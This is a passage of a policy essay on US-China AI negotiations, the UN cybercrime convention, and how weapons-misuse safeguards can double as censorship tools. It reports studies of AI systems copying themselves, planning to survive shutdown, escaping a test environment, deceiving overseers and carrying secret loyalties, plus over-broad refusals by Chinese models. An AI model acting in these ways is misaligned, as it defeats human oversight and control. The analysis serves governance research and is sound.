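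In 2018 Russia and the United States sponsored rival resolutions, and the General Assembly passed both, creating two parallel sets of talks. The preamble to the Russian resolution affirmed a duty to combat "false or distorted news", and the United States and its allies voted against it, but they still joined the Russian-sponsored talks. Both sets of talks ended in consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. In July 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum.

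Russia's interference in the 2016 American election gave Western governments their own complaint about foreign information. The 2021 experts' report noted a worrying increase in states' "covert information campaigns". Western diplomats could still distinguish secret foreign operations from citizens' criticism of their government, but they could no longer say that content was entirely outside the scope of talks on network security.

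States were able to agree on the 2015 text because they left most of the speech dispute unresolved, but that did not ensure they would follow it. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia's expert had agreed that states should avoid this kind of damage to critical infrastructure.

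### The UN cybercrime convention

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it, and later promoted a UN treaty to replace it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* describes how the proposed treaty's subject broadened from "cybercrime" in a 2016 Russian draft to "information crime" by 2017, and then to any use of information technology "for criminal purposes" in the 2019 General Assembly resolution that started formal talks. Under that last description, posting a forbidden opinion from a phone is the same broad type of crime as hacking. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* notes that governments could not agree on the treaty's name until the final week of negotiations.

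Several governments proposed offences that would have covered political speech, but none of these offences appears in the treaty. Russia's list included extremism, incitement to subversion and the justification of Nazi crimes. Jordan wanted to outlaw insults to religions or states, Egypt the spreading of "strife" and "sedition", and China false information that could cause serious social disorder.

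The final text instead has a closed list of 11 offences. Seven resemble Budapest's provisions on forgery, fraud and offences against computer systems. The other four cover child sexual abuse material, grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent and laundering the proceeds of crime. Even Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), which calls the treaty deeply flawed, credits democratic states with getting the problematic crimes removed.

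#### The safeguard and the vote

Article 6 contains the treaty's main human rights safeguard. Its second paragraph bars any interpretation of the treaty that would permit the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression, conscience and peaceful assembly. Iran tried to delete that paragraph on the last full day of substantive talks in August 2024. The committee rejected the proposal by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia and India voted for deletion.

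The agreement survived the vote. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2024) records that after voting on individual provisions, the committee approved the whole convention without a vote. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025). Russia and Iran signed it at the Hanoi ceremony and India signed in September 2026, even though it still contained the paragraph all three had voted to remove.

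This shows that a safeguard clause need not drive away governments that dislike it, though those governments may not expect the clause to constrain them much. Article 6 refers to international human rights law, which Russia and China already interpret in ways that permit their censorship.

#### Who has signed

Seventy-two parties signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi, and 96 had signed by December 4, 2026, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Britain, Australia, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and so far has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

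The United States joined the consensus in 2024 but has not signed. Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that signing would face significant opposition at home and that American officials were absent when the committee met in January 2026.

States do not fully agree even on the content offences that remain in the convention. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that when Qatar ratified, it rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it considers them contrary to Islamic law and its social values.

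#### Why rights groups still object

Rights groups mainly object that the treaty's powers cover far more than the crimes it lists. Governments can request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Each government sets its own sentences, so it can make a speech offence qualify by giving it a long enough maximum sentence. In Russia, spreading "false information" about the army can carry a sentence of up to 15 years. If Russia ratified the treaty, its prosecutors could use it to ask another party for an exiled journalist's account records, although the treaty does not list criticising the army as a crime.

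The country that received the request could refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. A German court would probably refuse in the journalist's case. A government friendly to Moscow might hand over the records, though it might have done so without the treaty.

Surveillance raises a further problem. Meduza explains that parties to the new treaty must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, themselves or through service providers, though they need not record everyone's traffic. It adds that the Budapest Convention has similar requirements. But Budapest was written mainly by democracies with courts that can block a warrant, while the new treaty is open to every government. The new treaty requires safeguards such as judicial review but leaves their details to national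 law.

Supporters can answer that criminals already use servers in countries outside the Budapest Convention, and that police need a lawful way to ask those countries for help with fraud or child abuse. That is a strong reason for a global treaty on the listed offences, but a weaker one for extending evidence requests to any crime a government chooses to punish with four years in prison.

#### Speech offences return in a protocol

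The dropped offences may return in a protocol. Tennant (2024) reports that before the final session, governments that wanted a longer list of crimes had begun to support a protocol on "additional crimes". At that session, the Russian delegation said Western delegations had earlier said such offences could go into a protocol but now would not agree on one. According to UNODC, the UN office that supports the talks, the General Assembly then gave the committee a mandate to negotiate a protocol on additional offences "as appropriate".

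*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a draft that Russia submitted in June 2026. The draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and it has a catch-all provision for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. China's August proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It could also make companies liable for providing technical support if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

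China's proposal therefore brings AI into the UN dispute over speech while American and Chinese officials discuss AI dangers elsewhere. A false report about a flood is no more dangerous to a listener when AI has written it, but AI can produce such reports more cheaply and in greater numbers. Anjum and Abdalla argue that existing offences can apply to crimes committed with AI, and that governments should identify a real gap in the law before adding new offences.

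Britain has proposed a similar test, asking whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a gap. Norway opposes new offences where the technology does not materially change the underlying act. The United States considers the protocol talks premature because the convention has not taken effect, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The committee is due to consider the protocol in January 2027.

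A dispute over speech has also delayed the treaty's institutions, even though its list of crimes leaves out political speech. In January 2026, governments could not agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty, mainly because they disagreed about admitting outside organisations. Tennant reports that opponents of open access wanted to restrict what observers could discuss, particularly criticism of governments.

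### How the drafting devices fared

| Device | Where negotiators used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optional protocol | Racist material, Budapest | The United States joined the main treaty and stayed out of the protocol |
| Exclusion clause | Content, Dubai | 55 of 144 delegations did not sign |
| Safeguard clause | Human rights, UN cybercrime convention | Survived a vote, but has not been tested in practice |
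| Closed list of offences | Budapest and the UN cybercrime convention | Kept political speech offences out, but evidence powers reach beyond the list |

The optional protocol has the best record because it lets governments adopt a speech rule without imposing it on others. It worked at Budapest because supporters of the protocol also wanted the main treaty for its own sake. Russia's 2024 complaint shows the risk of using a protocol to postpone a dispute. A government that gives up a demand in exchange for a possible protocol will expect negotiations on that protocol and may treat a refusal as bad faith.

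The Dubai exclusion clause failed to reassure because the treaty's spam article still dealt with messages. Negotiators could have cut that article or limited it to what officials can judge without reading messages, such as forged sender addresses or traffic that overloads a network. Either change would have answered Kramer's objection about content, though the United States might still have refused to sign for other reasons.

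A safeguard clause is most useful when it gives someone a specific power. Article 6 contains a general promise not to suppress rights, but each government decides for itself whether it is keeping that promise. The right to refuse a politically motivated request is more practical, because a ministry or court in another country can use it to withhold records. Neither clause helps someone whose own government holds the evidence.

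A treaty's list of offences keeps others out only if the treaty's powers are limited to the offences on that list. Negotiators of the Budapest and UN conventions listed the crimes carefully but then allowed evidence-sharing for many others. An AI agreement could have the same gap if it named only catastrophic dangers but let governments demand user records for any security investigation.

Negotiators also have to decide how easily others can add to the list later. The UN convention needs at least 60 parties before their conference can consider adopting a protocol, and a protocol binds only the countries that join it. The convention has three ratifications so far, so Russia and China can negotiate over new speech offences in January but cannot soon get them adopted under it.

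## Can the catastrophic risks be defined without defining forbidden speech?

The negotiators in Dubai wrote a rule about spam and could not convince everyone that it did not regulate the content of messages. An AI agreement could face the same objection, because chatbots produce text and many safety tests consist of reading it. Drafters can still define weapons uplift, loss of control and self-replication by what people can do with a model or what the system itself does, without deciding which political statements are acceptable. This works much less well for mass persuasion, incitement to terrorism and AI that keeps a government in power.

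### Weapons uplift as a topic and as a measurement

The simplest rule on chemical weapons would forbid AI systems from answering any question about hazardous chemicals. In August 2015 a warehouse full of them exploded in the port of Tianjin and killed 173 people. Chinese regulators closed or suspended 50 websites for spreading rumours about the explosion. A ban on the whole topic would cover questions about which officials had let the warehouse operate, as well as a farmer's question about storing pesticide. It could still miss someone who broke a weapons project into ordinary questions about laboratory technique.

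The alternative is to measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Researchers give two groups of non-experts the same task, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and the model. The difference between their results is the uplift. Anthropic ran such a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, asking participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. The graders needed to know biology, but they did not have to judge political speech, such as claims about Taiwan.

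Trials like this are slow, and someone with a good written plan is still far from having a weapon. Governments would also have to agree on how much uplift is too much. But if one government wanted the limit set at twice the internet-only score and another wanted five times, they could compromise on a number in between.

Some Chinese experts already describe the danger by comparing AI with other tools. In March 2026 Tsinghua CISS published a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. In one essay, Xiao Qian, the institute's deputy director, discusses tests in which a model without safeguards helped non-experts understand complex chemistry faster than conventional searching did. The model had no secret data. Xiao attributes the danger to its ability to combine and explain scattered information, which lowers the barrier to entry.

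American law contains a similar comparison. California's *SB 53* (2025), which regulates the developers of the largest models, covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than one of these models, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook is not covered. The exclusion applies less clearly to the danger Xiao describes, where every fact is public but only the model has put them together. A treaty could settle this by basing the exclusion on whether the assembled answer, not each fact in it, is available elsewhere.

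Developers often use a simpler test that comes closer to a topic ban. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a threshold set by the American developer xAI, whose model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" on biology and chemistry. The company developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and included some harmless ones. An answer rate is easy to calculate, but what it measures depends entirely on who writes the list of restricted questions. If a government added questions about Tiananmen, the same formula would also measure censorship.

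Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from the harm instead. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, works out the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so, and uses those capabilities as the threshold. An agreement could define weapons uplift this way and still let developers use answer rates as a quick check, provided that every restricted question related to those capabilities.

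### How Chinese and American documents classified the dangers

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the two countries' positions. It draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line, extracted 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and sorted these by the risk or governance method they discussed.

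They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement but important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases. Two of the researchers graded each subject independently and resolved their disagreements through discussion. They did not calculate a formal measure of consistency between the two graders.

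| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
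| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The catastrophic risks come under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap was only moderate, although advocates of a narrow agreement consider these subjects the most promising. Within that category, Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some on cyberattacks. They found some Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and escape from human oversight, but these came up far more in American documents.

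The two countries also classified weapons differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank, had published a safety benchmark with more than 20 test items. It listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory for violations of laws and regulations that also included gambling and pornography. President Biden, by contrast, asked in his 2023 executive order on AI how much AI added to the danger compared with the internet, and whether the same systems could help defend against it.

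The CAICT category determines what a tester looks for. A tester who treats hazardous chemicals as forbidden content checks whether the model produces a forbidden answer. This does not measure uplift, meaning whether the model makes a weapon easier to build. A Chinese and an American laboratory could therefore both report testing a model for chemical risks, although only the American one had measured uplift. CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines", which removed the word "content" but did not by itself change the test.

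This comparison describes the first half of 2024. Most of the American quotations came from the executive branch, and many of those came from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chinese documents have also changed since then.

### Where Chinese standards put weapons and runaway systems now

In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework, which divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the second group as cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version added a third class for wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low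 to extremely serious, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

China Daily reports that Framework 2.0 places weapons among real-world threats. This is a clear change from the CAICT benchmark, because the framework separates weapons from objectionable content. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The framework also names extremist groups and terrorists as people who might acquire that knowledge through AI.

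The phrase "knowledge and capabilities" combines the two ways of defining uplift. The framework's proposed remedy is closer to the definition by topic, since developers are to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. This may be a sensible precaution, and it needs no political judgement as long as it covers only weapons. But a developer could remove every document on nerve agents and still not know whether the finished model helps a novice.

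The documents that developers test against have changed less. In February 2024, a TC260 document told companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). Siddiqui and colleagues found that one version of the committee's standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. The national standard now in force still lists neither these weapons nor loss of control. An American negotiator could therefore quote Framework 2.0 to show that Beijing recognises these dangers, but could not assume that Chinese companies have to test for them.

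### Loss of control without a rule on what models say

The evidence for loss of control is mostly in what a system does. Testers can tell a system to stop and see whether it does. They can also check whether it switched off its monitoring or used an account without permission. A system that copied passwords would fail such a test and one that shut down on request would pass, whether it praised or criticised the Communist Party.

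Some definitions are loose enough to cover speech. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature and proposes two dimensions: the system no longer operates according to established rules or human wishes, and people lose their ability to operate and manage it.

Suppose a Chinese chatbot names people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989, although its developer trained it not to. It is out of control in the first sense, because it has broken an established rule and ignored its developer's wishes, but not in the second, because its developer can still take it offline in a minute. A treaty that used only the second sense would leave Chinese law to deal with the chatbot's answer. The wording matters because the Party has its own reasons to care about control. Sheehan and Singer describe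 its fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's".

Framework 2.0 recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Both countries could accept a requirement for a working switch of this kind. A government could also use the switch to silence a chatbot for political reasons, but it can already do that by ordering the company to close the service.

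Deception is harder to separate from speech, since a system usually deceives people by telling them something. xAI's threshold for loss of control uses a test called MASK, on which its model must be dishonest less than half the time. MASK establishes what a model appears to believe, then pressures it to say something else. If a treaty required honesty in general, an American official could complain that a Chinese model lied when it called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, and Chinese officials would have similar complaints about American models.

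A rule against AI deception can avoid defining forbidden speech if it covers only deception about the system's own abilities and actions. Chinese and Western scientists took this approach in March 2024 at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* prohibits systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely or able to cross one of its other red lines. This rule would cover a model that hid its ability to copy itself, but not one that gave the wrong death toll for the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

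### What the self-replication tests measured

Self-replication is the easiest of the three dangers to define without mentioning speech, because a tester can look for a second copy and see whether it runs. Researchers at Fudan University reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate themselves. Systems with greater general ability tended to do better. In some cases a system copied itself out without explicit instructions, or made plans to survive a shutdown command.

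In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark of the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. It tested whether models could obtain money and computing power, get hold of their own parameters, set up a copy on another machine and keep it running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models often failed at identity checks and at setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, but were improving quickly.

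By May 2026 researchers had combined the two main steps of self-replication, breaking into a machine and copying over both the model and the software needed to run it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes the first test to combine them. It cites an earlier experiment that achieved a 70 percent success rate with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, but gave the model direct access to the target machine. No earlier experiment had shown a copy repeating the process against a new target.

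These experiments measure different things, and a treaty would have to choose between them. The Fudan experiment tested whether a system can copy itself, and the 2026 experiment also tested whether it can get past another machine's defences. Neither shows that a copy has escaped from a company. But experts in Shanghai and London could repeat any of these tests and compare the results without discussing what the copies would say.

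Under the Beijing red line on replication, no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. If the test is ability, the 11 systems at Fudan had arguably crossed the line by early 2025, and the rule would forbid many existing models. If the test is action, a developer could release a system that can copy itself as long as it has not done so without permission, and the rule would allow a response only after an escape. An agreement could treat ability and action separately, requiring stronger safeguards once a model has the ability and a report if it ever uses it.

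Developers have not settled how much the ability to self-replicate matters on its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes how Anthropic's safety policy at first required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 the company downgraded replication to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for them. The paper also reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a test environment without copying itself. A rule limited to replication would have missed that incident, which is a reason to keep loss of control on the list too.

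### Three lists compared

The Beijing red lines show that Chinese and Western scientists could write a list without mentioning political speech. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, they presented the list the next day to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically. However, no government adopted it, and scientists can agree on wording more easily than ministries that will have to enforce it.

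SB 53 is narrower and has legal force. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

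Both conditions help keep politics out of the definition. A chatbot that insulted a president or spread a false rumour about an election would usually meet neither. If a rumour started a riot in which 60 people died, the harm would be large enough, but the model would not have done any of the three things. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators could change that number without bringing any speech into the definition.

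The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers a wider range of risks. CSET lists four that developers must always assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Developers must then look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that these can include risks to fundamental rights and society, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

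| Subject | Beijing red lines | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction | Expert-level help with creating or releasing one | Always assessed |
| Cyberattack | Autonomous attacks causing serious losses | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Power seeking, and deception about the red lines | Evading the control of a developer or user | Always assessed |
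| Self-replication | Copying without human approval and assistance | Not listed separately | Not one of the four main risks |
| Mass persuasion | Not listed | Not listed | Always assessed, as harmful manipulation |
| Other risks | The list is "non-exhaustive" | Excluded unless legislators amend the law | Developers must look for them |

Only the Californian list is closed. The scientists in Beijing said they would add to theirs at later meetings, which is harmless in a statement of principle but would worry a government signing a treaty. Other groups already have broader lists. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) discusses weapons and loss of control alongside a category for "human rights & justice". The Future Society also helped launch a campaign in September 2025 for governments to agree on enforceable red lines. Including human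 rights gains a campaign supporters, but in a treaty it would bring Chinese censorship back into the negotiations.

SB 53 would need one change before two rival states could use it, because it excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", meaning the US government. China would ask for the same exemption, and each government would then decide what counts as lawful for its own agencies. This would keep censorship and surveillance out of the agreement, but it would also exclude any weapons programme that a government had authorised. Negotiators could keep such programmes covered by exempting government activity only when it involves none of the listed dangers.

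### Mass persuasion

The lists differ most on persuasion. GCSP's article puts mass persuasion among four risks that "nobody disputes", on the grounds that AI could manipulate people with a precision and scale that earlier propaganda never reached. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers the company's own models, leaves persuasion out and defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a danger when Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents, but removed it from its list in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September.

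Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability in the Chinese documents. But they pointed out that Chinese rules have long singled out algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so Beijing could easily come to share the concern. It now seems to be doing so. Xiao's essay for Tsinghua CISS lists disinformation and "cognitive manipulation" alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and calls AI-enabled disinformation a near-term risk that the international community broadly recognises.

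The two governments could therefore agree to a text that includes the word "manipulation" while meaning different things by it. Suppose someone abroad used AI to write a million personal messages urging people in Hong Kong to boycott an election. Beijing would call this manipulation and a threat to national security. Many American officials would call it political speech and reserve the word "manipulation" for a Chinese campaign that posed as American voters.

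Researchers can measure persuasion much as they measure weapons uplift. They ask people's opinions before and after talking to a model, and compare the change with a control group's. But this doesn't distinguish harmful persuasion from beneficial persuasion, since a model that persuades parents to vaccinate their children may score as high as one that persuades them not to. Almost any increase in a stranger's ability to make a nerve agent is bad, whereas an increase in the ability to persuade is bad only if the message is false, harmful or dishonestly delivered. Someone would have to judge the message, and in doing so decide which speech is acceptable.

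Drafters could try to regulate only how messages are delivered. For example, they could prohibit governments from running networks of fake accounts in each other's countries or using AI to impersonate real officials. Investigators can identify an impersonation without deciding whether its politics are acceptable. But a general ban on fake accounts would also catch dissidents who hide their names for safety, as the spam article in Dubai could have caught the newsletter that Lin Hai helped. A rule limited to governments would avoid that problem, but it would address foreign interference and need its own negotiations. Putting persuasion in the same text as pathogens would give each side a reason to hold up the weapons rules until it was satisfied on propaganda.

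### Incitement to terrorism

Terrorism looks like an easier subject because both governments fear it. According to GCSP's article, in May 2026 Bessent promised a US-China protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". A protocol on access to weapons capabilities would fit the narrow list, but one on terrorist propaganda would not.

Chinese rules treat terrorist propaganda as one kind of forbidden political content. The TC260 document that Wasil and Durgin quote lists the promotion of terrorism and "other extremist ideologies" in the same group as subversion, separatism and harm to the nation's image. In the Tsinghua CISS collection, the legal scholar Li Qiang puts terrorist attacks in the same category as attempts to split a country or influence its elections. Li also defines non-state actors as broadly as possible, including companies, universities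 and non-governmental organisations.

Propaganda is a real danger. Another of the institute's researchers, Sun Chenghao, describes how supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video of an AI-generated newsreader after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Sun suggests that China, the United States and Europe could jointly develop AI models that recognise extremist narratives and recruitment messages in several languages, so that authorities can block them early. Sun says counterterrorism measures should not systematically violate privacy or free speech, but should not be weakened too much by concern for privacy.

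To train such a model, the governments would have to label examples of extremism. In 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang listed "abnormal" beards and face veils as signs of extremism. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for a decade that the group still existed. Beijing objected strongly. UN members have been negotiating a general convention on terrorism since 2000 without agreeing on a definition. The First Amendment would also make it harder for Washington to promise to suppress an ideology than to share information about a specific plot.

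A weapons clause can avoid defining terrorism by requiring developers to withhold dangerous help from everyone who lacks authorisation, whether they are jihadists, criminals or students. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend discussing how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, and note that both countries want to prevent the theft of model parameters. A rule against theft can also ignore the thief's beliefs, since it depends only on whether the owner gave permission.

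### AI that entrenches a government

Some writers count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that a regime that could never fall would destroy humanity's future, as extinction would. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could let a small group seize power, even in a democracy, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

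None of the three lists names this danger directly. The Beijing red line on power seeking forbids an AI system from unduly increasing its own power, but does not cover a government that uses AI to increase the government's power. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires deaths, injuries or property damage, so it would not cover a regime that used AI to stay in office peacefully. The EU code comes closest, because harm to democratic processes is among the further risks that developers may have to consider.

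If a US-China agreement covered entrenchment, China's political system would become the subject of the negotiations. The Chinese constitution calls the Communist Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and Chinese law requires AI services to support that system. A rule against AI that entrenches a ruling party would therefore prohibit what Beijing requires of every registered chatbot. Xi has called China's political system a red line, so Chinese officials would almost certainly reject the whole agreement.

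States could address part of the danger with a narrow agreement against secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues worry that developers or intruders could build these into a model so that it obeys one person while appearing to serve its owner. Neither Trump nor Xi would want an army that used such a system. The agreement would cover whom the system obeys and whether its owner knows, not the political opinions it expresses. But it would not affect loyalty that the law openly requires, so a government could still use AI to stay in power.

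## Do safeguards against weapons misuse also build tools for censorship and surveillance?

Most of the tools developers would need to stop their models from providing weapons uplift can also block political speech, even if a treaty defines uplift without mentioning politics. A developer can turn a filter for nerve agents into a filter for the Tiananmen protests by changing its training examples. Account monitoring can identify dissidents as well as people planning a poisoning. China already uses such tools on political content, so a duty to guard against weapons misuse would add little to what its censors can do. The duty could do more harm in countries that have not yet built these tools.

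### Filtering training data

Before training a model, a developer can run a program over the collected text to discard documents on an unwanted subject, such as weapons, so the model never learns from them. To censor politics instead, the developer only has to change the keywords or examples the program uses to identify what to discard.

In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried filtering dangerous biology out of the data used to train models. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well on other subjects. They also resisted prolonged attempts to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the conversation.

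Hacking ability has proved harder to remove. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced that it had reduced this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

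Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They did not ruin the model's ordinary programming, since the released version came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a general coding test.

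Moonshot's result shows that a filter can target one subject, but that a skill is hard to remove when a model can rebuild it from related knowledge. Reading about other subjects would not, however, let a model work out political facts, such as that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Data filtering may therefore work better for censorship than for preventing cyberattacks. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have already removed much of the material on protests from the Chinese-language internet, so a model can inherit those gaps even if its developer filters nothing.

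### Training a model to refuse

Developers also show a model many requests with better and worse replies, and adjust its parameters to make it more likely to produce the better ones. If they mark refusals as the better replies to questions about nerve agents, the model learns to refuse those questions. They can train it to refuse political questions in the same way, by marking those refusals as better.

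Some Chinese models seem to have learned political facts and then learned not to repeat them. CEIAS cites a 2025 experiment in which Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's internal reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the answers reworded them or left them out.

These refusals can depend on details as small as a city's name. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a Kimi model gave a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and recommended official channels. A refusal to help make a nerve agent should not depend on the city. The researchers also asked Chinese models to label political requests instead of answering them. Three of the models correctly labelled 95 percent of simple criticism as involving no attempt to organise people. Yet the Chinese models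 together refused 42 percent of requests to write such criticism in English. Their refusals were broader than necessary, given how well they could distinguish criticism from organising.

A company that downloads a model also gets any refusals trained into it. *Guided Intelligence*, a report published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. Removal is possible with effort, though. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Anyone with an open-weight model can try to train away its refusals about weapons in the same way.

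### Classifiers on requests and replies

A classifier is a separate program that reads a message and scores how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. One classifier can check the user's request, and another can check the model's reply as it appears and stop the reply if the score gets too high.

Anthropic published a system of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in January 2025. Its staff list permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model turns the list into a large set of example requests and replies, in several languages and with various disguises. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on these examples. In a test with 10,000 prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent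 to 4.4 percent.

The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. At ten million conversations a day, that would be about 38,000 extra refusals. A version published in January 2026 refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needed much less computing.

A company could build a political classifier by using the same method with a different list. Anthropic considers it an advantage that the list is easy to change, because new dangers appear, but a censor would value that too. Chinese companies already have political classifiers. Pan and Xu quote the internet regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which companies including 360 improved their "semantic recognition models" to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately.

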